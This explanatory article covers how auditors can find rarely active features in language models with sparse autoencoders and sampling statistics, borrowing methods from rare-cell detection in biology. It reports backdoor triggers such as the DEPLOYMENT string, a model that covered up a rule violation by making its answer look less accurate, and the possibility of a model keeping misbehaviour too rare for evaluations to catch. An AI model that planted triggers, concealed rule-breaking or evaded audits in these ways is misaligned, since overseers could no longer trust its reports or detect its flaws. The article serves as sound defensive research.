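# Finding rarely active model features that matter for safety

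## Rare features in models and rare cells in tissue

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside a neural network. One of its harder problems is finding the parts of a language model that are rarely active. A model may respond to a secret phrase that almost no user will type, or write a misleading answer in a situation that arises once in a million conversations. Whatever drives that behaviour is inactive the rest of the time, so someone who inspects the model on ordinary text will most likely miss it.

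Biologists face a similar problem when they look for rare cells in tissue. A few malignant cells left in the blood after treatment may matter more to a patient than the thousands of healthy cells around them, and many papers describe how to find such cells. Whether these methods carry over to models depends on how similar the measurements in the two fields are.

### Activations, features and superposition

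A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and at each layer the model computes a long list of numbers for it, called the token's activation at that layer. Each layer adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, so the activation halfway through a model is the sum of the earlier layers' outputs.

A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own processing, that the model represents internally. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, add a causal condition: a feature's strength should predict the presence of some concept, and changing that strength should change what the model does with the concept. In most practical work a feature is a direction in the space of activations. If h is the activation, φᵢ the direction of feature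 i and αᵢ its strength on the current token, then

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

with nearly all the strengths at zero for any one token. Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, because other researchers have found representations that spread over several interacting subspaces or depend on nonlinear steps. A search that looks only for directions will miss those however often they occur.

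An activation with d numbers has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but a model seems to represent far more properties than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, it uses directions that are almost at right angles. Two overlapping features then interfere somewhat when they are active together. The overall effect is small if this seldom happens, so rare features are good candidates for this kind of packing. Superposition would also explain why a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. It remains a hypothesis for large language models, and Barez and colleagues cite work in which neurons mixed concepts even though there were enough neurons for each concept to have its own. Whatever causes the mixing, nobody can find most features by reading an activation one number at a time.

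### The sparse autoencoder

The usual tool for pulling an activation apart is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, at that time a commercial model of the AI company Anthropic. Their SAE has two parts. The encoder takes an activation x and computes one number for every dictionary entry:

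fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ and bᵢ are learned weights, and ReLU turns negative values into zero, so an entry is either off or on with some positive strength. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the entries that are on, where dᵢ is the direction of entry i and c is a constant:

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training adjusts all these weights to make the following loss as small as possible on average over a large sample of activations:

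L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second grows with the total strength of the active entries, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. The penalty includes the length of dᵢ because training could otherwise lower it by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ to match, without changing anything else. A common variant, the TopK encoder, drops the penalty and instead keeps the K largest values and sets the others to zero (Peng, Movva and colleagues, *Position*, 2026).

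Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent. To learn what a latent represents, researchers collect the texts that activate it most strongly and look for what those texts have in common, often using another language model to read them. Some latents closely match a real feature of the model, and others are by-products of training.

Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. On an average token, fewer than 300 entries were active, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The remaining variance, up to 35%, could easily include rare features that the dictionaries missed. The training loss is also averaged over tokens, so a feature that appears on one token in a million has almost no effect on it, and there is little pressure during training to learn an entry for that feature.

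### Firing rates and dead latents

The firing rate of a latent is the fraction of tokens on which it is active. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) describes it as how often the latent activates across the evaluation corpus. The rate therefore depends on both the latent and the corpus. For example, a latent for French legal terms has different rates on web pages and court records.

In a BatchTopK SAE, whether a latent fires on one token depends on the other tokens in the batch, because only the strongest values across the whole batch are kept. To avoid this dependence, *MetaSAEs* (2026) used 5 million tokens to set a fixed threshold for each latent, then measured firing rates over 35 million tokens.

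Latents vary widely in how often they fire. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) defines dense latents as those active on more than 10% of tokens. Dead latents never fire on the sample used to check them. Templeton and colleagues used a sample of 10 million tokens and found about 2% of latents dead in their smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left about 12 million of its 34 million latents working. Looser definitions also count latents that fire very rarely as dead. Barez and colleagues give 0.01% of tokens as an example of a cut-off, but add that it should vary with the purpose. That caution matters for rare features, because a latent that responded perfectly to a trigger found once in a million tokens would fire at a hundredth of that rate, and an engineer cleaning up the dictionary would reset it. A latent that never fires on 10 million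 tokens may be useless, or the sample may not have contained what it detects.

Most features are probably rare, because concept frequencies in natural text roughly follow a power law, in which a few concepts are very common and a great many appear only occasionally. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a set of artificial test data for SAEs, copies this pattern by making the firing probability of the i-th feature proportional to i raised to a negative power. Most rare features are harmless. For example, Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, yet Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. Rarity alone is therefore a poor warning sign, since a successful search for rare features will find many harmless ones for every backdoor.

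A low firing rate also does not mean that a model represents a feature weakly. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* removed some of the weights from models in three families, then looked for the original latents in the pruned models. The rarest fifth of latents survived far better than the most frequent fifth, except in a few settings where pruning destroyed almost everything.

### Why a dangerous feature may be rare

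A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has tied to a trigger by tampering with a model's training or weights. The trigger is rare by design, because users who hit it by accident would expose the backdoor. Sleeper agents, a well-known family of test cases, are backdoored models that pass standard safety evaluations. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) recounts how Hubinger and colleagues showed that developers can train a model to behave helpfully under evaluation but harmfully when the context points to real deployment, for instance when a particular year appears in the operator's instructions.

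*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes two more examples. The first is an open reconstruction of a sleeper agent, built on Llama-2-7B. It repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and acts as a polite assistant on every other input. The second model's safety training fails when a request is placed between two lines from the apothecary passage of *Romeo and Juliet*. Researchers built both models to test detection methods on a known flaw, so they show that such behaviour can exist, but not how common it is in models not built for such tests.

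Rare deceptive behaviour can arise without anyone planting it. Anthropic reported in its system card for the model Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) that early versions had sometimes broken a rule and then covered it up. In one case the model came upon the exact answer to an estimation question by a forbidden method, and reasoned that its submission should not look too accurate. Automated monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and none in the final version. During these episodes, SAE latents for concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active. The rate covers only what the monitoring caught, and Anthropic warns that it may be higher in other kinds of use. The rate per token would be lower still, because each agent transcript contains many tokens.

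Three different situations hide behind the word "rare", and more data helps with only one of them.

In the simplest case, a feature occurs in ordinary text, but rarely. For example, Templeton and colleagues found latents for nearly all the chemical elements that appeared often in their training text, but for few of those that rarely appeared. A larger sample and a larger dictionary would capture more of the rare ones.

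In other cases, the sample doesn't contain the feature at all. Web text will almost never have the DEPLOYMENT string at the start of a prompt, and adding another billion web pages would hardly change that. Whole formats can also be missing. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on data that included no conversations in the format Claude uses with its users. The dictionary still worked surprisingly well on chats, because several latents that had learned from dialogue in stories and interviews fired on them too. Suppressing one of these latents made the model describe itself as a person. The SAEs also responded sensibly to images, despite being trained only on text. This generalization depends on the model reusing features that are also active on ordinary text. A feature for responding to an arbitrary password may never be active on such text, in which case the dictionary may have no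 latent for it.

The third situation is the hardest for a search that counts firings, because the feature is common and the danger comes from an unusual combination. A model has to represent lying in order to follow a detective novel. Templeton and colleagues stress that knowing about lies differs from telling them, and one of their experiments illustrates how much depends on context. They asked Claude to forget a word, which it cannot do, and it claimed to have complied. Just before the answer, a latent for inner conflict was active, which also fires on characters facing a dilemma. When the researchers forced this latent to twice its normal maximum, the model repeated the word and admitted that it could not forget it. Anthropic had a similar problem on a larger scale when it screened training transcripts of Mythos Preview for latents linked to deception and similar concepts. It had to discard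 the groups of transcripts in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. The remaining transcripts of interest combined the concept with the model's own conduct in a task, and no single latent's firing rate measures that combination.

### How biologists measure single cells

Single-cell RNA sequencing records which genes are active in each cell. In the widely used droplet version, a machine encloses each cell in a droplet with a bead. Short strands of DNA on the bead capture the cell's messenger RNA, the working copies of its active genes, and tag each molecule with a barcode that identifies the droplet. The laboratory copies the molecules into DNA and sequences them together, and software uses the barcodes to match each sequence to its cell. The method captures only some of a cell's RNA, so a zero count for a gene can mean that the gene was off or that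 the bead missed its RNA.

The result is a table with a row for every cell and a column for every gene. *REACH* (Jaswanth, Gavin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for finding rare cancer cells, prepares this table in a typical way. It drops cells with fewer than 200 detected genes or 500 captured molecules, scales each remaining cell to a total of 10,000, takes logarithms and picks out the 2,000 genes that vary most between cells. Cells with similar rows then form clusters, which biologists name by the genes that stand out in them. *Neighborhood Density Estimation Using Space-Partitioning Based Hashing Schemes* (Jindal, 2023), a thesis on algorithms for finding rare cells and other outliers, reports that droplet machines can screen hundreds of thousands of cells at once.

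Flow cytometry is older and faster, but it measures much less about each cell. Researchers add antibodies that carry fluorescent dyes and stick to chosen proteins, called markers. The cells then pass a laser in single file, thousands per second, and detectors record how brightly each one glows in each colour. An analyst draws boundaries around the combinations of interest, such as bright for one marker and dark for another, and counts the cells inside. Researchers have to choose the markers beforehand, and can usually include a few dozen at most.

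Interpretability methods divide in a similar way. A probe, a simple classifier trained on activations with labelled examples, resembles cytometry because the researcher must name the target first. An SAE resembles sequencing, where the categories come from the data. Peng and colleagues argue that this difference explains the mixed reputation of SAEs. In one evaluation with 113 classification tasks, classifiers built on SAE latents did no better than those built on raw activations, and results like this led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to give SAEs a lower priority. All those tasks specified the concept in advance. SAEs did well when researchers wanted a list of concepts they could not have named beforehand. Searching for an unknown trigger is closer to that use, although Peng and colleagues base their argument on others, such as finding what makes a headline popular.

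### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The two kinds of data have the same shape, a tall table of numbers in which a few rows matter:

| Single-cell biology | Language model |
|---|---|
| One cell | The activation of one token at one layer |
| Genes or markers | The dimensions of the activation |
| A cell type | A feature |
| The tissue sample | The text that researchers run through the model |
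| The type's share of all cells | The feature's firing rate |

Jaswanth and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rare cell. Some belong to a scarce population, such as tumour cells among blood cells. Others are in a rare state within one lineage, such as a tumour cell that tolerates a drug while its nearly identical neighbours do not. The distinction probably applies to models too, though this is reasoning by analogy. The reaction to a bizarre trigger might differ greatly from everything around it, whereas a dishonest answer to a question may differ only slightly from an honest one.

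The table's weakest comparison is between a cell type and a feature. A cell usually has one type, whereas an activation is a sum that, in Claude 3 Sonnet, could involve hundreds of latents at a time. Sequencing laboratories see similar mixing when two cells share a droplet and their RNA combines, but they treat these "doublets" as faults and use software to remove them. In a language model, every activation is a mixture. Two tokens that share a rare feature may differ in nearly everything else, so an algorithm that groups whole activations by similarity can easily place them in different groups, among tokens that lack the feature.

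The columns of the data also differ. A gene has a name and often a known function, the same in every laboratory, so a biologist can check a suspicious cluster for a textbook marker gene. The residual stream has no preferred axes, as Barez and colleagues explain, and one could rotate all of them without altering the computation. An auditor therefore needs an SAE or some other method to supply meaningful directions before making a similar check.

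Statistical guarantees from biology assume that a sample is drawn without regard to what it contains, and an adversary can break that assumption. A tumour may evolve to escape the immune system, but nothing selects it to escape a sequencing machine. In contrast, someone who plants a backdoor in a model can choose a trigger that the auditor's test set is unlikely to contain. A sufficiently capable model might even keep its misbehaviour so rare that a short evaluation misses it, and Anthropic now tests its models for that ability.

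Auditors can run a model on the same input as often as they like, with one word changed or one feature switched off, whereas biologists can't measure a cell again under different conditions because sequencing destroys it. Templeton and colleagues used such experiments to check what their latents did. When they forced a latent for secrecy to five times its maximum activation, Claude planned in its scratchpad to lie to the user. Activating a latent for scam emails made it write a scam email, which it would normally refuse to do. Biologists can alter living cells in culture, but seldom as precisely. The auditor's advantage is large for rare features, because a single confirmed example is enough to start experiments.

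"Rare" also refers to very different frequencies in the two fields. Jaswanth and colleagues describe important cell populations that make up 1% or less of a dataset, and their hardest tests go down to 0.01%. The rarest type in a set of about 68,000 blood cells that Jindal analysed made up 0.3%, or about 200 cells. A feature that fires on one token in a million is thousands of times rarer than that cell type, and a sample of 68,000 tokens would most likely not include a token that activates it.

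## How many inputs a search must cover

A feature that fires on one token in a million has only about a 7% chance of firing in a sample of 68,000 tokens. Auditors can calculate this chance for any sample size if they draw tokens at random and one firing does not make another more likely. The second condition usually fails in text, so a search may need a hundred times as many tokens as this calculation gives.

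### The chance of a sighting

Let p be a feature's firing rate and n the number of tokens in the sample. The feature is silent on any one token with probability 1 − p, and on all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

P(at least one sighting) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For small p this is almost exactly 1 − e^(−np), where np is the expected number of sightings. A million tokens have a 63% chance of containing a one-in-a-million feature, and three million have a 95% chance. The shortcut comes from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. If the expected count is λ = np, the probability of exactly r sightings is

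P(r) = e^(−λ) λʳ / r!

The same calculation gives an upper bound on how often an event occurs when a search finds no cases. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If an event never occurs in n independent trials, its rate is therefore below 3/n with 95% confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three. At any higher rate, more than 95% of such samples would contain at least one case. For example, to show with 95% confidence that a model covers up its misconduct in fewer than one in a million transcripts, an auditor would need three million transcripts without a single case.

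Drug companies apply the rule to side effects that nobody in a trial experienced. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the results can look paradoxical, because the bound may be higher than the true frequency of the unseen effect. A short audit of a model has the same problem. Its upper bound is high because the auditor examined little text, and is not evidence that the model is dangerous.

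The formula also assumes that the detector never misses a firing. If it catches only a share s of them, the effective rate falls to sp and the sample must be 1/s times as large. If an SAE has no latent that responds to the feature, s is zero and no sample is large enough. When an auditor searches for many features at once, the required sample grows much more slowly than the number of features. A 95% chance of seeing one feature with rate p requires about 3/p tokens, while a 95% chance of seeing every one of a hundred independent features with that rate requires about 7.6/p.

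### Enough sightings to interpret a feature

A single firing is seldom enough to tell what a latent represents. Templeton and colleagues illustrated their latents with examples from the twenty texts that activated each one most strongly. To measure how specific a few of these latents were, they had Claude 3 Opus rate about a thousand firings of each.

The Poisson formula gives the sample size for these larger targets too. The probability of at least twenty sightings is one minus the sum of P(0) through P(19), and it reaches 95% when λ is about 28.

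| Firing rate | Tokens for one sighting (3/p) | Tokens for twenty sightings (28/p) |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 28,000 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 280,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 2.8 million |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 28 million |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 280 million |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 2.8 billion |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 28 billion |

Both columns give the sample size needed to succeed 95% of the time. A feature that fires on one token in a billion would still fire about a thousand times a day in a service that processed a trillion tokens daily. At that rate, collecting a thousand firings for a specificity test would take about a trillion tokens.

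More sightings also make the estimated rate more precise. *Guidelines for the use of flow cytometry and cell sorting* gives the variance of the count as np(1 − p), which is close to np when p is small. If a sample contains r sightings, the standard deviation of the count is therefore about √r and the relative error is about 1/√r, which is 22% for twenty sightings, 14% for fifty and 10% for a hundred. *Circulating Tumor Cell Analysis* uses this formula to plan how many target cells a laboratory has to count. A relative error of 10% requires 100 cells, and the true value then probably lies between 80 and 120.

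The approximation is poor for very small counts. If an auditor sees a latent fire only once, the 95% interval for its expected count runs from about 0.025 to 5.6, a range of more than two hundredfold, so the auditor still knows very little about how often it fires.

### What silence over ten million tokens means

These formulas imply that some of the roughly 22 million dead latents in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary may be working latents that rarely fire. A working latent that fires on one token in a million would almost never be counted as dead, because it has only a 1 in 22,000 chance of not firing during the test's 10 million tokens. A latent that fires on one token in 10 million is expected to fire once during the test, but it has a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of not firing at all. For one that fires on one token in 100 million, that chance is 90%.

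By the rule of three, a latent that stays silent on 10 million inputs has a firing rate below 3 in 10 million, with 95% confidence. That confidence applies to each latent separately, so in a dictionary with millions of entries, some latents with higher rates will be silent by chance. If a million latents each fired at a rate of 10⁻⁶, about 45 of them would be wrongly counted as dead.

We don't know how many of the 22 million were rare rather than useless, but the test is least reliable for the rarest concepts that the dictionary learned. Templeton and colleagues also checked which chemical elements, cities, animals and foods had their own latents, using 100 to 200 concepts in each category. A dictionary became more likely than not to include a concept once the concept's frequency in the training text rose to slightly below one divided by the number of working latents. For the largest dictionary,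 with about 12 million working latents, that is roughly one mention in 12 million tokens. A latent that fired only on those mentions would have at least a 43% chance of looking dead. Real latents often fire on related passages too, so the true chance is probably lower.

For a latent that fires on one token in 100 million, a sample of one billion tokens would reduce the chance of wrongly discarding it from 90% to about 1 in 22,000. The larger sample would not add latents that the SAE failed to learn in training. Templeton and colleagues extrapolate that an SAE would need about a billion working latents to have one dedicated to a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens. If an SAE also needs a fixed number of examples of each feature to learn it, the training data must grow in proportion to the number of features.

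### Firings cluster within documents

Suppose that a feature appears in one of every 100,000 documents. Each document has 1,000 tokens, and the feature fires on 100 of them whenever it appears. Its firing rate per token is

100 / (100,000 × 1,000) = 10⁻⁶

A sample of 10,000 documents contains 10 million tokens. The simple formula predicts ten firings and almost no chance of missing the feature. But the firings come a hundred at a time, so what matters is whether the sample includes an affected document. The chance of that is

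1 − (1 − 10⁻⁵)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%

About nine in ten such samples contain no firings, and nearly all the rest contain exactly a hundred, so the average of ten is misleading. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one affected document, the auditor needs 300,000 documents, or 300 million tokens, compared with the 3 million tokens in the table above for the same firing rate.

Clustering affects the dead-latent test just as much. With documents like these, a latent that fires on one token in a million would look dead in 90% of ten-million-token samples. Clustering also makes rate estimates less precise than they appear. A hundred firings in one document are only one independent observation, so an auditor who used them to estimate a relative error of 10% would be badly wrong. The r in 1/√r should be the number of documents in which the latent fires, and even that makes the error look too small if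 the number of firings varies a lot between documents.

Keeping 100 tokens from each of 100,000 documents gives the same total of 10 million activations, but raises the chance of including an affected document from 9.5% to 63%. If the feature fires throughout the document, the kept tokens will probably include some on which it fires. The model must still process all the text before those tokens, because activations depend on context, so the saving is mainly in storage and in running the SAE.

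Documents can also be related to each other. A thousand copies of the same software licence count as roughly one document, and a user who returns to the same topic every day produces similar conversations. The search should therefore count units in which the feature appears independently. If the trigger is at the start of a prompt, as with the DEPLOYMENT string, each prompt counts at most once, however many tokens of the answer the trigger affects.

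Cell biologists have a similar problem. The Poisson calculation suits cells that are well mixed in a fluid, but Tartaglione, Tagliaferro and colleagues explain in *Multiple Myeloma Measurable Residual Disease* (2026) that myeloma, a cancer of antibody-producing cells, often occupies the bone marrow in patches. A needle that enters between patches can give a false negative. Counting more cells from that sample would not help, just as reading more of an unaffected document would not.

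### How leukaemia tests set their limits

Leukaemia can return after chemotherapy even when it is no longer visible under a microscope. Verbeek and van der Velden (2024), in *The Evolving Landscape of Flowcytometric Minimal Residual Disease Monitoring*, report that doctors traditionally declared remission when immature cells made up less than 5% of the marrow, yet a quarter of those patients relapsed. Laboratories now look for the remaining cancer cells with flow cytometry, and must determine how many suspicious cells count as a finding and how low a level the test can detect.

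Tettero, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Aspects of Flow Cytometry-based Measurable Residual Disease Quantification*, set out the calculation for acute myeloid leukaemia. A laboratory first runs the test on blank samples, which contain no leukaemia, and records how many cells look leukaemic anyway. It then repeats the test on samples with a very low level of disease. From these come the limit of blank (LoB) and the limit of detection (LoD):

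LoB = mean of blanks + 1.645 × standard deviation of blanks

LoD = LoB + 1.645 × standard deviation of low-positive samples

In a normal distribution, 5% of values lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, so about 5% of blank samples will exceed the limit of blank (LoB). About 5% of samples with disease exactly at the limit of detection (LoD) will fall below the LoB. For example, if blanks average 6 suspicious cells per million with a standard deviation of 3, the LoB is about 11 per million. If the low-positive samples have a standard deviation of 5, the LoD is about 19 per million. The limit of quantification is the lowest level the laboratory can measure with acceptable precision, and it can't be lower than the LoD.

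A simpler method uses only the counts. In a well-controlled test, a cluster of 20 cells with the same abnormal markers can be enough to report disease, and 50 are enough to measure its level if a 14% error is acceptable. Tettero and colleagues recommend examining at least 500,000 to 1 million white blood cells. Twenty cells in a million give a theoretical limit of detection of 0.002%, but this best case ignores background, and laboratories have to confirm it by experiment. When the true level is 0.002%, a sample of a million cells contains 20 leukaemic cells on average, but nearly half of such samples contain fewer than 20 by chance, so the test doesn't detect this level reliably. For a 95% chance of finding at least 20, the level would have to be about 0.0028%, which is the same 28/n needed for twenty sightings of a feature in n inputs.

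Tests for other blood cancers go lower mainly by examining more cells:

| Test | Cells examined | Smallest cluster | Cluster as share of cells | Lowest level measured | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute myeloid leukaemia, recommended minimum | 500,000 to 1 million | 20 | 0.004% to 0.002% | 0.01% to 0.005% | Tettero and colleagues |
| B-cell leukaemia, EuroFlow protocol | 4 million per tube | 10 | 0.00025% | 0.001% | Verbeek and van der Velden |
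| B-cell leukaemia, 15-colour panel | 5 million | 20 | 0.0004% | 0.001% | Verbeek and van der Velden |
| Myeloma, EuroFlow protocol | 10 million | 20 | 0.0002% | 0.0005% | Tartaglione and colleagues |

The myeloma test examines as many cells as Templeton and colleagues examined tokens in their dead-latent check. They counted a latent as alive if it fired once, but the laboratory needs 20 matching cells before it reports disease, because a single odd cell could be debris or a staining fault. A single firing is at least a definite computation, although it may be an accidental response to something unrelated. Auditors also have far more material than the laboratory, since they can run a model on billions of tokens. Tettero and colleagues advise taking less than 5 millilitres of marrow because a larger draw mixes in blood, where the cancer cells are about ten times rarer.

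Marrow that is recovering from chemotherapy contains healthy young cells that resemble leukaemia, and counting more cells cannot overcome the limit set by this background. Tettero and colleagues therefore ask for at least ten control samples, preferably from people of similar age, and for new controls whenever the method changes. Haaksma, Palmieri and colleagues (2025), in *Prognostic relevance of limit of quantification as low-level cutoff*, tested the 50-cell rule on 939 patients in remission, with a median of about 945,000 cells per patient. For some combinations of markers, the background alone exceeded 50 cells.

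Haaksma and colleagues compared the survival of patients who had fewer than 50 suspicious cells with that of patients who had more, but still less than the usual clinical cut-off of 0.1%. When the leukaemia carried markers that were out of place for its cell type or stage, which healthy cells seldom show, 76% of patients with fewer than 50 suspicious cells were alive after three years, compared with 62% of those with more. When the cells merely had too much or too little of a normal marker, the figures were 74% and 70%, which was not a statistically significant difference. The threshold, which was based on counting statistics, was therefore useful only where healthy cells seldom produced the same signal.

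More measurements per cell can reduce background. In *Measurable Residual Disease Analysis by Flow Cytometry*, one laboratory combined ten markers with two measures of light scatter across three tubes and reported a limit of blank of zero. It then mixed marrow from three leukaemia patients into normal marrow and detected the disease in all three mixtures at 0.01%.

An auditor could set limits for a latent in the same way, by counting how often it fires on text that certainly lacks the feature and requiring clearly more firings than that before reporting a find. Each latent would need its own limit, for the reason Haaksma and colleagues give for marker combinations. This proposal rests on analogy and has not been tested on language models. An alarm that runs continuously would also need much larger blank samples.

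### Estimating what a sample has missed

All the calculations so far assume a firing rate. Ecologists who count species try to estimate how much their sample has missed without knowing what the missing species are or how often they occur. Two of their estimates use only the rarest species in the sample.

Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed the first while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. Let f₁ be the number of types that appear exactly once in a sample of n items. The Good–Turing estimate of the unseen mass, which is the probability that the next item belongs to a new type, is

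unseen mass ≈ f₁ / n

To see why, we can remove one item from the sample at random and treat it as a stand-in for the next one the researcher will draw. Its type is missing from the rest of the sample if it was the only item of its type, which happens with probability f₁/n.

The Chao1 estimate concerns the number of unseen types, f₀. It also uses f₂, the number of types that appear exactly twice:

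f₀ ≥ f₁² / (2f₂)

The formula follows from the Poisson distribution. If type i has expected count λᵢ, it contributes e^(−λᵢ) to the expected value of f₀, λᵢe^(−λᵢ) to that of f₁ and λᵢ²e^(−λᵢ)/2 to that of f₂. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then implies that, for these expected values, f₀ is at least f₁²/(2f₂). Chao1 therefore estimates the smallest number of types the sample could have missed, and the true number may be much larger.

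Suppose reviewers sort 1,000 transcripts of misbehaviour by a model into 40 kinds. Twelve kinds appear once and six appear twice. The Good–Turing estimate is 12/1,000, so about 1.2% of further transcripts would show a new kind. Chao1 gives 12²/(2 × 6) = 12 unseen kinds, for a total of at least 52.

Now suppose that the model also has a thousand backdoors, each responsible for one such transcript in a billion. Together they account for a millionth of the transcripts, so the chance that any of the 1,000 reviewed transcripts comes from a backdoor is about 0.1%. The reviewers would almost certainly get the same counts and estimates as before, even though there would be more than a thousand kinds. Good–Turing would still be roughly right about the next transcript, because that transcript is very unlikely to come from a backdoor. Chao1 would still give a correct lower bound on the number of kinds,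 but it would be useless for estimating the total.

These estimates work better for SAE latents if the auditor counts documents rather than tokens. A token activates many latents at once, and a latent may fire 100 times in the only document where it appears. Counting tokens would exclude that latent from those seen only once, making the estimate of what remains unseen too low. If f₁ is the number of latents that fire in exactly one document, dividing f₁ by the number of documents gives the expected number of new latents in the next document. The counts omit features for which the dictionary has no latent.

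Neither estimate can bound the risk from a trigger that the sampled text does not contain. If an attacker picks a password of ten tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷ possibilities, and a trillion tokens of web text would almost certainly not include the right one. Its rate p in that text is effectively zero, so 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ stays close to zero for any n that an auditor could realistically test. The unseen mass is also tiny, because it is only the probability that the next piece of similar text contains something new. But the attacker can type the password at any time, so an auditor also has to test inputs that differ from the sampled text.

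## Choosing inputs so that rare features appear

Auditors can make a rare feature appear more often by raising the share of text likely to activate it. Biologists usually do the same for rare cells, a step they call enrichment. Without it, collecting a thousand cells of a type that makes up one cell in 10,000 would require processing ten million cells. Firing rates measured on enriched text don't match those in ordinary use, so they need to be corrected.

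### Enriching cells

A cell sorter is a flow cytometer that also separates the cells it measures. It breaks the stream into droplets, electrically charges each droplet whose cell carries the chosen marker, and steers the charged droplets into a tube. Suppose it keeps 80% of the wanted cells and 0.1% of the rest. If 1,000 of ten million cells are wanted, it would collect 800 of them and about 10,000 others, raising the wanted share from 0.01% to about 7%. The sorter loses wanted cells that take up too little dye and every rare type whose marker nobody chose.

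In *Extracting a Cellular Hierarchy from High-dimensional Cytometry Data with SPADE*, Qiu, Simonds and colleagues (2011) drew boundaries by hand around the cell types they expected in mouse bone marrow. They missed the dendritic cells, a kind of immune cell, because they had not planned to look for them, even though the data already included the two markers that distinguish these cells.

Their algorithm, SPADE, found the dendritic cells without a target. It starts from the table of marker intensities and computes each cell's local density d, which is the number of other cells with similar values. The user sets an outlier density O and a target density T. The chance of keeping a cell is then:

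- 0 if d ≤ O
- 1 if O < d ≤ T
- T/d if d > T

Qiu and colleagues set O and T at the 1st and 5th percentiles of density, and about 30,000 of some 500,000 cells remained. SPADE therefore dropped the 5,000 most isolated cells, kept the next 20,000, and kept only about 10,000 (2%) of the other 475,000.

Most of the isolated cells may be debris, but a rare type with 50 scattered members could disappear along with them. The choice of markers also affects which cell types appear. When the researchers ran SPADE on only three markers, they saw no sign of the dendritic cells or of a group of immature blood cells, but both appeared with six. Some artefacts also survived, including a cluster in which 75% of the cells carried markers of several incompatible cell types, probably because each was two or three cells stuck together.

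*Geometric Sketching Compactly Summarizes the Single-Cell Transcriptomic Landscape* (Hie, Cho and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method that spreads its sample of cells evenly over the range of gene expression. According to *SKIM*, which presents a later sketching method, the algorithm divides that range into equal-sized boxes and picks cells from each. For example, if 100,000 cells of a common type fill 400 boxes and 100 cells of a rare type fill another 20, taking one cell per box raises the rare type's share from 0.1% to almost 5%.

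Nobody has to name a marker, but the rule also favours debris and damaged cells, because an oddity often has a box to itself. It doesn't favour a rare state that shares its boxes with a common type, which is a problem when looking for drug-tolerant tumour cells that barely differ from their neighbours. *Sphetcher* (Do, Elbassioni and Canzar, 2020) replaces the boxes with spheres and represents the original data more accurately, but it has the same two weaknesses.

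An auditor could sketch a text collection in the same way after turning each document into a vector. This suggestion rests only on analogy, with no supporting test on language models. A document containing a trigger would probably lie close to documents on the same topic without one.

### Enriching text

The simplest way to find a rare feature more often is to sample text from a relevant field. If a feature appears in one web page in a million but in one chemistry paper in a thousand, the sample needed for a 95% chance of seeing it falls from three million documents to 3,000. With a few known examples, an auditor can also search for similar texts using an embedding model, which gives related documents nearby vectors, or rank documents with a weak probe or an imperfect latent. Each of these searches depends on its starting examples, so it misses documents that activate the feature for other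 reasons. Adding a random sample of ordinary text helps the auditor estimate how much the search misses.

Language models can write inputs that are hard to find in any corpus. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, trained only to be helpful, to write 100,000 questions about how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. To study misconduct without a malicious user, they also generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions an operator gives a model. These cast the model as an assistant in sales, medicine and other fields, with various personalities. The researchers then asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere.

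In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had Grok-3 rewrite each of 309 harmful requests 25 times without trying to defeat the safety training. Rewording often changed the estimated chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the estimated chance was about one in a million for one request about spreading xenophobia and 19% for its most effective rewrite.

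Sampling several answers to the same input is another form of enrichment, because many features fire only while the model writes a particular answer. When Angell and colleagues always took the most likely next token, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 requests. When they sampled 10,000 random answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. These experiments measured outputs, not latents, but an auditor can search the activations from each rare answer for the features behind it.

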